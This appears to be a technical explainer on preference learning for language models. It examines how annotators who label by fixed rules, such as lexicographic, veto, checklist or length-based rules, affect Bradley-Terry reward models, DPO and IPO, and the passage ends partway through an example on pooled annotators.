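# Annotators who label by rules, and what preference learning makes of their labels

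## How preference learning assumes people choose

Preference learning trains AI systems on human judgments of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when people can recognize good behavior but nobody can write down a formula for it, as with a chatbot's answers. Annotators, usually paid contractors, make these judgments. To learn from their choices, a developer needs a choice model, which is a formula for the probability that a person picks one option over another. The standard formula describes someone who considers everything about both outputs, forms an overall impression of each, and errs at random, more often when the outputs are close in quality.

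Some annotators instead apply a written guideline, count ticks on a checklist, or pick whichever answer is longer. Developers put these choices in the same training data and fit the same formula to them. Whether that matters depends on how the formula turns choices into scores.

### From comparisons to a trained system

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip showed better behavior. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers fitted a scoring model to the answers and trained the robot to score well. The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time.

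The three-step training method that became standard for chatbots comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT.

1. Annotators write example answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains a language model to imitate them.
2. Annotators rank several answers to the same prompt. The developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score.
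3. The developer trains the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of step 1.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and is now one of several stages of training. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and describes it as mainly a way to shape style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi,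 2026) shows that direct preference optimization keeps the same choice formula, while several related methods replace it with another.

Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five-point or eight-point scale. According to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, developers commonly discard that detail and train on a binary label that records only which answer won. They can then estimate how much better the winner was only from how often it wins, using the formula.

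### The Bradley-Terry formula

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

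The training loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer one point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training minimizes the average loss, which is the same as maximizing the probability of the observed choices under the model.

Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 73 choose A. If d is A's score minus B's, the total loss is −73 log σ(d) − 27 log σ(−d), which is smallest where σ(d) = 0.73. A 73% win rate therefore corresponds to a score gap of ln(73/27), or almost exactly 1. Similarly, a win rate of 88% corresponds to a gap of about 2, 95% to about 3, and 50% to 0. If all 100 choose A, no finite gap minimizes the loss, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In real datasets, most pairs get only one or a few labels, so the reward model has to estimate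 these frequencies by pooling similar pairs.

Putting every output on a single scale also means that some comparisons determine others. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi note that real preferences can break this pattern and even run in a circle (A over B, B over C and C over A) when a different attribute dominates each comparison.

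### How reliable is the annotator?

Researchers often add a parameter, β, for the annotator's reliability. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) defines a Boltzmann-rational person as one who chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(β·r), where r is the option's score. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap multiplied by β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the better option more often. For a score gap of 1, they pick it 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

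*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the psychology behind the Boltzmann formula. Each option has some worth to the annotator, who perceives that worth with a random disturbance and picks whatever looks best at that moment. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, the annotator's choice probabilities match the Boltzmann formula exactly. The formula also has a simple closed form that is easy to optimize.

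Researchers cannot estimate β from labels alone, because β and the scores enter the formula only as a product. Doubling β and halving all the scores leaves every predicted probability the same. A 73% win rate may come from careful annotators judging two nearly equal answers, or from careless annotators judging two very unequal ones. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that estimating β requires a calibration task with scores fixed in advance. The plain Bradley-Terry model sets β to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the learned scores.

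### Disagreement as a measure of quality

All of this assumes that the rate of disagreement measures how much better one output is than the other. For this to hold, errors have to be random and become rarer as the real difference grows.

This can go wrong when the rate of disagreement reflects how visible a flaw is rather than how serious it is. Suppose one answer opens with a misspelled word, and 95% of annotators prefer the correctly spelled alternative. In another pair, one answer gives a dangerous drug dose. A quarter of the annotators notice and reject it, and the rest split evenly, so the safe answer wins 62.5% of the time. The fitted score gap is about 3 for the spelling mistake and about 0.5 for the dose.

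Christiano and colleagues had already modified the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. This caps the predicted win rate at 95%, but the added errors are still random.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object to this picture of people as noisy but unbiased, though they concede that simple models of people make learning more tractable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, argue more narrowly that a fixed β models every departure from the annotator's real preferences as uniform noise, when some kinds of question reliably mislead people.

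A Boltzmann model can be useful even if it doesn't describe accurately how people choose. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* also found that, with a fitted β, the model can approximate many known systematic biases well enough to improve the learned scores. But a positive β changes only the size of the score gap that the labels imply, not its direction. If most annotators consistently choose the worse answer to a given question, that answer still gets the higher score.

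### Labeling rules

A labeling rule is a fixed procedure that assigns a label based on a few features of the outputs instead of weighing all of them. Psychologists have long studied such procedures in consumer choice and similar tasks. Wichary and Smolen (2016), in *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection*, contrast them with full weighing, in which a person multiplies the value of each attribute by its importance, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total.

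A user asks a chatbot why sunsets are red and wants the reply in under 100 words. Answer A is 50 words long, correct but rather flat. Answer B is 90 words long, clear and friendly, with a helpful comparison to milk in a glass of water, but it is ten years off on the date of Lord Rayleigh's work on light scattering. An annotator who weighs everything will probably choose B, since the date hardly matters to this user.

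An annotator following a lexicographic rule chooses between two responses by the most important feature on which they differ and ignores the rest. If responses A and B tie on the word limit, and B is clearer but contains an error, an annotator who ranks the word limit first, accuracy second and clarity third chooses A. One who ranks clarity above accuracy chooses B.

Under a veto rule, the annotator rejects any output with a given defect, whatever its merits. If the defect is a false statement, the annotator rejects B and chooses A. If both answers had contained a false statement, the veto would have produced no label, and the annotator would have needed another way to decide.

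Under a checklist rule, the annotator counts the criteria each output meets and picks the output that meets more. Suppose the five criteria are that an output stays within the word limit, is accurate, is clear, is friendly, and offers an illustration. If output A meets two of them and output B meets four, the annotator picks B.

Then there are personal shortcuts, such as "pick the longer one". B wins, 90 words to 50.

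In an otherwise identical example, instead of giving the wrong date, B assures the user that sunglasses make it safe to stare at the midday sun.

| How the annotator decides | B has a wrong date | B has dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything | Usually B | Almost always A |
| Lexicographic, accuracy before clarity | A | A |
| Lexicographic, clarity before accuracy | B | B |
| Veto on false statements | A | A |
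| Checklist of five criteria | B | B |
| Picks the longer answer | B | B |

Only the annotator who weighs everything chooses B more or less often depending on how bad the error is. The Bradley-Terry model depends on that change because it is the model's only evidence that dangerous advice is worse than a wrong date.

Psychologists call a judgment compensatory if enough minor advantages can outweigh a major defect, and noncompensatory if they cannot. Full weighing and the checklist are both compensatory, though the checklist compensates too readily because it counts friendliness as much as accuracy. Lexicographic rules, veto rules, and choosing by length alone are noncompensatory.

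A single choice rarely shows which procedure produced it. *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task* uses a set of three washing machines in which weighing, counting and a lexicographic rule each lead to a different machine. It also uses an easier set in which all three procedures lead to the same machine, so a shopper's choice doesn't show which one they used.

A score can also reproduce some choices made by rules. Wichary and Smolen cite an observation by Martignon and Hoffrage that a lexicographic choice can be equivalent to a weighted sum if the weights are unequal enough. For three yes-or-no features, weights of 4, 2 and 1 are sufficient because each weight exceeds the sum of the smaller ones. Rule-based labels conflict with Bradley-Terry in their pattern of errors, and the conflict appears when a developer fits a reward model to them.

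### Where rules come from

Sometimes annotators label by a rule because their guidelines require it. Lambert describes the instructions that developers and data vendors agree on as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. An annotator who follows a stated priority is reporting the developer's policy and may personally prefer the other answer.

Sometimes the annotator invents the rule to save effort. Weighing every quality is laborious, and Wichary and Smolen list time pressure and task complexity among the conditions that influence which strategy people use. Some qualities, such as length and formatting, are also visible at a glance, while others are much harder to check. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding that people judging language models tend to favor assertiveness over factuality, which is difficult to verify without outside help. How often people choose by such shortcuts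 is a question for laboratory studies.

Sometimes the annotator believes in the rule. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* connects noncompensatory choice with values that cannot be measured on a common scale. If someone thinks honesty and helpfulness cannot be traded against each other, then for them no amount of help makes up for a lie, and a veto on lies accurately reflects their view.

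The labels can be identical in all three cases, but a developer would want to treat the cases differently. If the rule comes from a guideline, the developer can rewrite the guideline. If it is a shortcut, the annotator might not stand by it given more time. If it is a conviction, preference learning is meant to capture it, and a correction for "bias" would erase it.

These errors are systematic. An annotator who errs at random may label the same pair differently the second time, and these errors tend to cancel across many annotators. Annotators who share a rule repeat the same label, so collecting more of their labels makes the result look more certain without making it more correct. Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues (2024) simulated labelers who used either a checklist-style count or a short decision tree on 15 datasets in *Active learning with human heuristics*. Algorithms that choose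 which items to have labeled next did markedly worse with these labelers, sometimes worse than random. The task was classification and the labelers were programs, so the result indicates how systematic errors can affect a learner but doesn't establish how real annotators behave.

Deciding by a rule is not necessarily bad judgment, either. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed that people often base a decision on a single reason, and that this suits conditions of limited time and knowledge. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, review cases in which using less information makes judgments more accurate. One reason is that anyone who estimates many weights from little experience will get some of them badly wrong. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, insist that whether a given rule works well is an empirical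 question. The answer depends on the task.

Horter and colleagues instead assume that people hold true preferences which a hasty judgment can obscure, and they try to recover what an annotator would have said without the bias. That is reasonable for an annotator who picks the longer answer at the end of a tiring shift. It fits poorly when an annotator has read both answers carefully, found dangerous advice in one, and rejected it to follow the guideline or their own conscience.

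## What a reward model infers from one annotator who follows a rule

An annotator who applies the same rule to every pair of outputs without error makes choices that never vary. Bradley-Terry training, however, infers the size of a score gap from how often choices vary.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from annotators who each have fixed personal biases and always answer a given question the same way. Answers still vary when a developer draws annotators at random from the population, and they fit the formula if the biases have a Gumbel distribution. All the randomness comes from drawing different people, so a single annotator supplies none. Pooling annotators who use different rules restores some variation but creates other problems.

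To make the arithmetic easy to follow, suppose the reward model scores an output by adding up points for its features. Real reward models are neural networks that process the whole text, but they learn from the same labels and still output a single number.

### A lexicographic rule on three yes-or-no features

Suppose the annotator ranks the word limit first, accuracy second and clarity third. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce every choice.

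| Within the limit | Accurate | Clear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | 4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | No | 0 |

In *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, Hogarth and Karelaia (2003) credit Martignon and Hoffrage with a related proof that a lexicographic rule always makes the right choice when each true weight exceeds the sum of the weights below it.

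Hogarth and Karelaia also go through all 28 pairs that these eight outputs can form. In 19 of them, one output is at least as good as the other on every feature, so any positive weights give the right answer. In eight more, the weights also have to be in the right order. Only one pair requires the first weight to exceed the other two combined. It compares an output that only meets the word limit with one that is accurate and clear but too long. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 get that pair wrong and the other 27 right.

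So a score can represent the annotator's choices, but the gaps between scores don't reflect how serious an error is. In the sunset example, the flat but accurate answer scores 6, and the friendly answer scores 5 whether it contains the wrong date or the dangerous advice about the sun.

### Why the scores have no natural size

With weights of 4, 2 and 1, adjacent outputs in the table differ by one point, which implies a 73% win rate for the better one. This annotator picks the better output every time, so doubling all the weights improves the fit, and doubling them again improves it further.

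| Weights | Average loss over the 28 pairs |
|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.118 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 0.036 |
| 20, 10, 5 | 0.0017 |
| 40, 20, 10 | 0.00001 |

As with a unanimous vote on a single pair, there are no best weights. Ford proved the general condition in 1957. As *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains, best-fitting scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item. A consistent ranking fails this condition because the lowest item never beats anything. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the simplest case, a player who has won at least once and never lost, whose estimated score goes to infinity.

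In practice, developers stop training at some point and often add a penalty on large scores. These choices determine the size of the score gap. Suppose the annotator always prefers A to B, and the developer minimizes −ln σ(d) + (λ/2)d², where d is A's score minus B's and λ is the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty strength λ | Fitted gap | Predicted win rate for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 84% |
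| 0.01 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% |

The annotator behaves identically in all three rows. Without any penalty, the gap grows by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in training time. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for a 10% chance of a random answer flattens the loss sooner, but a larger gap still fits slightly better than a smaller one, so the gap still depends on training time.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyzes logistic regression on data that some set of weights classifies perfectly, as is the case here. The weights keep growing, but their proportions converge very slowly to the maximum-margin solution, which makes the narrowest gap as wide as possible for a given overall size of the weights. The proof covers models that add up weighted features, and extends to deep networks only in a restricted setting.

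For the 28 pairs, the maximum-margin weights for the word limit, accuracy and clarity are in the exact ratio 4:2:1. To separate every pair by at least one point, clarity needs a weight of at least 1, accuracy needs at least 1 more than clarity, and the word limit needs at least 1 more than the other two combined. An annotator who considers the word limit slightly more important than accuracy gives the same labels as one who considers it inviolable, so training arrives at the same ratio for both.

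The proportions also depend on which pairs the developer shows the annotator. If no two outputs in the training data differ on all three features, the weight on the word limit only has to exceed the weight on accuracy by 1, and the proportions become 3:2:1. An output that only meets the word limit then scores 3, the same as one that is accurate and clear but too long. The reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, although the annotator would always choose the one within the word limit.

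The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. If the annotator is perfectly consistent, the model can recover only the order of the responses, not the relative distances between them.

### What this does to direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Let h measure how far training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's:

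h = ln[π(chosen) / π(rejected)] − ln[π₀(chosen) / π₀(rejected)],

where π gives an answer's probability under the trained model and π₀ its probability under the original model. The loss is −ln σ(τh). The coefficient τ is supposed to limit how far the trained model drifts from the original. (Many papers write it as β, the letter that also stands for annotator reliability.)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with τh as the score gap, so when a label never varies, the loss keeps falling as h grows. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two possible answers, where the original model gives each with probability one half and the annotator always prefers the first. DPO moves toward giving the first answer 100% of the time, whatever the value of τ, so the protection against drift from the original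 model fails when the labels are most consistent.

DPO can also fail when the labels only look consistent. If 80% of people prefer an answer and a developer asks three of them, all three will choose it about half the time. If the developer asks only one, the sample is always unanimous. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) explain that having so few labels, as is typical, leads DPO to assign scores that tend toward infinity. In the published version, they add that even the preferred answers' probabilities sometimes go to zero. This can happen because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls faster.

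Ordinary RLHF, which trains a separate reward model, often avoids this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this is because the reward model underfits this annotator's labels. Its ideal scores would also be infinite, but regularization keeps them finite, so the drift penalty still limits how far the policy drifts.

DPO training has to stop somewhere as well, and Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out where. Suppose updates become negligible once the slope of the loss falls below a small tolerance ε. Training then stops at

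h = (1/τ) ln(τ/ε − 1), if τ is greater than 2ε.

If τ is smaller than that, the slope is too shallow from the start and the model hardly moves. h is largest when τ is about 4.6ε and declines beyond that, but neither quantity describes the annotator.

Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, using plain gradient descent and very small values of τ. At the smallest values, the model stayed close to where it had started, although a smaller τ is usually expected to permit more drift. At larger values, drift did increase as τ fell, from a KL divergence per token of 0.54 at τ = 0.01 to 0.83 at τ = 0.002. Optimizers that adapt their step sizes partly hide the lack of drift at very small τ, but it reappeared with one of them when τ was small enough.

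### A bounded alternative

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. It replaces the Bradley-Terry score with the share of other outputs that an output beats. That share can't exceed 1, so a perfectly consistent label can push the model only so far. For a dataset of comparisons, the loss becomes

(h − 1/(2τ))².

IPO training moves h toward a fixed target and then stops. In the example with two answers, IPO gives the preferred answer 51% of the time at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1, so τ again controls how far the model drifts from the original. A small experiment used three answers and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO converged on the top answer at every value of τ tested, while IPO stayed closer to the original model when τ was large. Both are toy problems that don't involve a language model.

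*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring IPO, which is that DPO's implied score has no upper limit and can outweigh the drift penalty.

But bounding the gap does not make it any more informative about how much better one output is than the other, because every pair has the same target, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. Whether the preferred output corrects a date or removes dangerous advice, training pulls h toward 1/(2τ).

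When IPO combines many comparisons, the gap between two outputs reflects how many other outputs fall between them. If the eight outputs in the first table are equally common, each step up the table adds one eighth to the share of outputs beaten, and the weights again come out in the proportions 4:2:1. Suppose instead that half of all outputs meet the word limit but are neither accurate nor clear, and the other seven types share the remaining half equally. The gap between the outputs scoring 5 and 3 is then four times the gap between those scoring 7 and 5, even though the annotator's rule hasn't changed, because the common output lies between only the first pair.

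### When a feature varies continuously

The weights 4, 2 and 1 depend on features having only a few levels. Suppose instead that accuracy can take any value between 0 and 1. The annotator always prefers the more accurate output, however small the difference, and looks at clarity only when accuracy is equal. No score, even a nonlinear one, can represent this rule. Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, trace the result for real-valued features to Debreu in 1954.

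Mark Dean's lecture notes contain a short proof (Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*). Adapted to this example, it goes as follows.

1. At each level of accuracy, a clear output must score higher than an unclear one. The two scores mark the ends of an interval on the number line.
2. Any more accurate output must score higher than both. The intervals for different levels of accuracy therefore never overlap.
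3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, and no two intervals contain the same one.
4. There are too few fractions to go around. They can be listed one after another, while the levels of accuracy between 0 and 1 cannot.

Shi and colleagues prove that a score exists exactly when at most one feature has uncountably many levels (more than even an infinite list can hold) and any such feature ranks last. A score therefore exists for an annotator who checks a word limit first and then prefers the more accurate output, because no lower-ranked feature needs room between levels of accuracy.

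Dean shows that any finite or even countable set of outputs has a score that orders it correctly, so a developer can always fit the labels at hand, and the fit will not reveal the impossibility. But the fit may need to put more weight on accuracy as the smallest difference in accuracy between outputs shrinks. If clarity is worth up to one point and the accuracy of any two outputs differs by at least 0.01, accuracy needs a weight above 100. If the smallest difference is 0.0001, it may need a weight above 10,000. Among 100 outputs with accuracy spread at random between 0 and 1, the smallest difference averages about 0.0001. Among 1,000 outputs, it averages about one in a million. A larger dataset can therefore require a greater weight on accuracy, and any score already fitted will get some new close pairs wrong.

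Real annotators can't see a difference of one in a million, so this strict rule is an idealization. A person who ranks accuracy first will more plausibly ignore small differences in it and move on to the next feature. Ignoring small differences can make the person's choices circular.

### A threshold that produces a cycle

The annotator now chooses the output with fewer errors if the error counts differ by two or more, and otherwise chooses the shorter one.

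| Output | Errors | Words |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 300 |
| Y | 1 | 200 |
| Z | 2 | 100 |

The annotator prefers Y to X because their error counts differ by only one and Y is shorter, and prefers Z to Y for the same reason. But the annotator prefers X to Z, because X has two fewer errors and a difference of two is enough to matter. The annotator is not being careless and would give the same three answers tomorrow.

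No score can put Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z. If each error is worth a fixed number of words, the first two choices imply that avoiding one error is worth less than 100 words, but the third implies that avoiding two is worth more than 200.

If the developer collects equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives X, Y and Z the same score, because each item wins one comparison and loses the other. A chain of wins leads from each item to every other, so Ford's condition holds and the best scores are finite, whereas a consistent ranking would push the gaps between scores toward infinity. But the equal scores are useless for predicting this annotator's labels. They give every pair a 50% win rate, as if the annotator had tossed a coin, even though the annotator follows the cycle consistently.

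With unequal numbers of labels, the developer's sampling decides the ranking.

| Labels for X–Y, Y–Z, X–Z | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200, 200, 100 | −0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 100, 100, 200 | 0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |

In the second row, the output with two errors ranks highest. The model predicts that the annotator will choose it over the error-free output 74% of the time, though the annotator never would. Reversing the mix of pairs reverses the ranking.

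IPO can't recover the rule either. Its theory doesn't require a consistent ranking, but if the three outputs are equally common, each wins the same share of its comparisons, so training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) shows that the problem remains when the annotator also makes random errors. The paper models a person who compares options on one feature and, when the difference is small, usually turns to a second. With suitable values, this person is more likely than not to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single score with the same kinds of noise and threshold can reproduce this cycle.

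A threshold can cause cycles when the annotator applies it to the difference between two outputs, because two differences that are each too small to count can add up to one that does. The word limit in the first example is also a threshold, but it causes no cycles because the annotator applies it to each output separately. Shi and colleagues' analysis implies the same distinction. If the annotator rounds each output's accuracy to a whole-number grade and compares the grades, a score consistent with the labels exists again.

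Marketing researchers have long studied such variants of the lexicographic rule. Hüyük and colleagues describe 2007 work by Kohli and Jedidi on models of consumers who treat some differences on an attribute as ties, or who don't compare attributes strictly one at a time. The term "lexicographic rule" therefore covers a family of procedures, and whether one score can represent an annotator depends on exactly how they handle near-ties.

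### How a veto becomes a price

Another annotator rejects any output that contains dangerous advice. If both outputs contain it, or neither does, the annotator counts minor merits, such as a friendly tone or a useful illustration, and picks the output with more.

Suppose no two outputs in the training data differ by more than three minor merits. A reward model that adds 1 point per merit and subtracts 4 for dangerous advice then fits every label. In the hardest case, a dangerous output with three merits scores −1 and a safe output with none scores 0, so the safe one still ranks higher.

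Now the language model produces a dangerous output with five merits. It scores 5 − 4 = 1, while the safe output with no merits scores 0. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that the annotator will prefer the dangerous output 73% of the time, although the annotator would reject it every time.

The penalty of 4 depends on how widely the merits varied in the data and has little to do with danger. If each merit is worth 1, 4 is the smallest penalty that separates every pair in the data by at least one point. If the pairs had differed by up to six merits, the same calculation would have given 7. Longer training doesn't help, because scaling the scores up to 10 per merit and −40 for dangerous advice still leaves the five-merit output ahead.

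If there is a fixed list of merits, a penalty that meets Martignon and Hoffrage's condition can never be outweighed. For example, a penalty of 6 is large enough when there are five possible merits worth 1 each. But qualities like detail and polish have no obvious maximum, and the developer would have to include comparisons extreme enough to teach the model the larger penalty.

An error on such an unusual pair can matter because training the language model can make rare outputs common. Training raises the probability of whatever scores highest, including rare outputs whose high scores are mistakes. The error would matter little if the reward model only had to judge ordinary outputs.

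Suppose 999 of every 1,000 answers are safe and have three merits, and one is dangerous and has eight. The reward model scores the safe answers at 3 and the dangerous one at 4. In the formula that Raheja and Pochhi give for the best compromise between score and drift, the trained model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At τ = 0.2, the share of dangerous answers rises from 0.1% to 13%.

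If the developer trains the reward model for longer on the same labels, the scores might double to 6 and 8 without changing how any pair is ranked. At the same τ, dangerous answers would then make up 96% of the output. The labels can't determine the scale of the scores, which controls how strongly the reward model's mistakes affect the language model's output.

### Familiar pairs and unfamiliar ones

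Developers commonly test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with annotators on pairs held back from training. Most of these models do well on that test. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 get the same result as weights of 40, 20 and 10. The wrong weights 4, 3 and 2 rank 27 of 28 pairs correctly, and the veto model makes mistakes only when two outputs differ by at least four merits.

Hüyük and colleagues used a simulation of cancer treatment to measure how much accuracy is lost when a single score is fitted to an expert with ordered priorities. The simulated expert prioritized keeping patients' average white blood cell count up to a threshold, then shrinking the tumor, with some random error. After training on 1,000 comparisons, a method that learns a single score predicted 89.1% of new choices correctly, while one that learns two scores in order of priority predicted 92.4%. The single score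 therefore recovered most of the ordering despite having the wrong structure. Treatment plans trained on the single score beat the clinicians' simulated behavior in 65.7% of comparisons, and plans trained on the two scores did so in 71.5%. The expert was programmed with two priorities, which favors the two-score method.

The same researchers then fitted both methods to about 2.5 million comparisons implied by real liver allocation decisions in the United States. They described each possible match by the patient's need, based on estimated survival without a transplant, and by the benefit, the extra days of life the organ would provide. The single score weighted need at 0.0137 per day and benefit at 0.0086 per day, so each day of need always counted as much as about 1.6 days of benefit. The ordered scores traded need against benefit at a nearly fixed rate when differences were small, but no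 amount of benefit could make up for a difference in need of more than 65 days.

The second result fits how the system works, since hospitals receive offers for their sickest patients first and consider benefit when deciding whether to accept. Under the single score, a patient with 100 fewer days to live would lose the liver to anyone who would gain 160 more days from it.

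## What pooling annotators with different rules does to the learned reward

Annotators who follow different rules disagree even when each person is perfectly consistent. Bradley-Terry training on their pooled labels treats that disagreement as the random errors of one typical annotator.

### Two rules that look like one noisy annotator

Suppose every output is either short or long, and either cites sources or doesn't. Of the annotators, 60% always choose the shorter output and 40% always choose the one that cites sources. When two outputs don't differ on the feature an annotator judges by, that annotator flips a coin. The developer gives each comparison to an annotator picked at random.

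If two outputs differ only in length, the 60% all choose the shorter one, and so do half of the other 40%. The shorter output therefore wins 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(80/20) = 1.386. If the outputs differ only in sources, the 40% all choose the one with sources, and so do half of the 60%. That output wins 70% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.847.

A reward model that adds up points for features would therefore give 1.386 points for brevity and 0.847 for sources. When a short output without sources is compared with a long one with them, the gap is 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.539, so the model predicts that the short one wins 63% of the time. When one output has both advantages, the gap is 2.233 and the model predicts that it wins 90% of the time, although every annotator chooses it.

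| Comparison | Actual win rate of the first output | Predicted from the first two rows | Predicted after fitting all pairs equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short against long, same on sources | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Sources against none, same length | 70% | 70% | 74% |
| Short without sources against long with them | 60% | 63% | 62% |
| Short with sources against long without them | 100% | 90% | 93% |

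No pair of weights matches all four rows, but the predictions are close enough that a developer might see nothing wrong. The weights make it look as if a typical annotator values brevity about 1.6 times as much as sources and would trade one for the other, but nobody on this team makes that trade. The small gap in the third row looks like a close call, but no annotator hesitated over it.

The weights measure how many people follow each rule. If a share p of the team follows a rule and everyone else ignores the feature it concerns, the reward gap is ln((1 + p)/(1 − p)). If the developer had hired equal numbers of each kind of annotator, both weights would be 1.10 and the preference for brevity would vanish, even though no annotator had changed their mind. The weight would also be the same whether the 60% cared a lot about brevity or hardly at all.

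A team with no differences between its members could also produce these labels. If each annotator chose at random for each comparison, looking only at length 60% of the time and only at sources otherwise, every win rate in the table would stay the same.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that, in general, anonymous forced choices reveal the average direction of preference but can't separate stable disagreement between people from random variation or ties that annotators had to break. A 50/50 split might mean that everyone is unsure and answers inconsistently, that half the team firmly prefers one output and half the other, or that everyone sees a tie and flips a coin. When two explanations fit the labels equally well, any test that uses only those labels must be wrong at least half the time under one of them. Repeated labels from the same annotator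 can supply some of the missing information.

A developer would respond differently to each explanation. More labels would average out random errors, but a firm split might require different behavior with different users, and a tie might require a better question.

### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Its examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator applied, and momentary errors of judgment. An annotator's private rule also fits the definition.

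Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is each output's average win rate against the other outputs in the comparison set. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of this result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

1. Training adjusts each output's score until no further adjustment reduces the loss. At that point, the output's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate.
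2. A single curve converts any output's score into its average predicted win rate, and the curve always rises.
3. An output with a higher actual average must therefore have a higher score.

In the 60/40 example, the short output with sources wins 83% of its comparisons with the other three. The short one without sources wins 57%, the long one with sources 43%, and the long one without sources 17%. The learned scores follow that order, and IPO produces the same ranking with the same mix of outputs.

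The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn at random, and a separate, freely adjustable score for every output. Real reward models score many outputs with shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues showing that a model that adds up weighted features can rank two outputs in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the other comparisons, which can outweigh the unanimous one.

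### How an unpopular output can change the winner

Suppose the outputs now vary more finely in length and number of sources. The 60% still choose the shorter output, and the 40% choose the one with more sources.

| Output | Words | Sources | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Y | 110 | 5 | 70% |
| Z | 200 | 3 | 20% |

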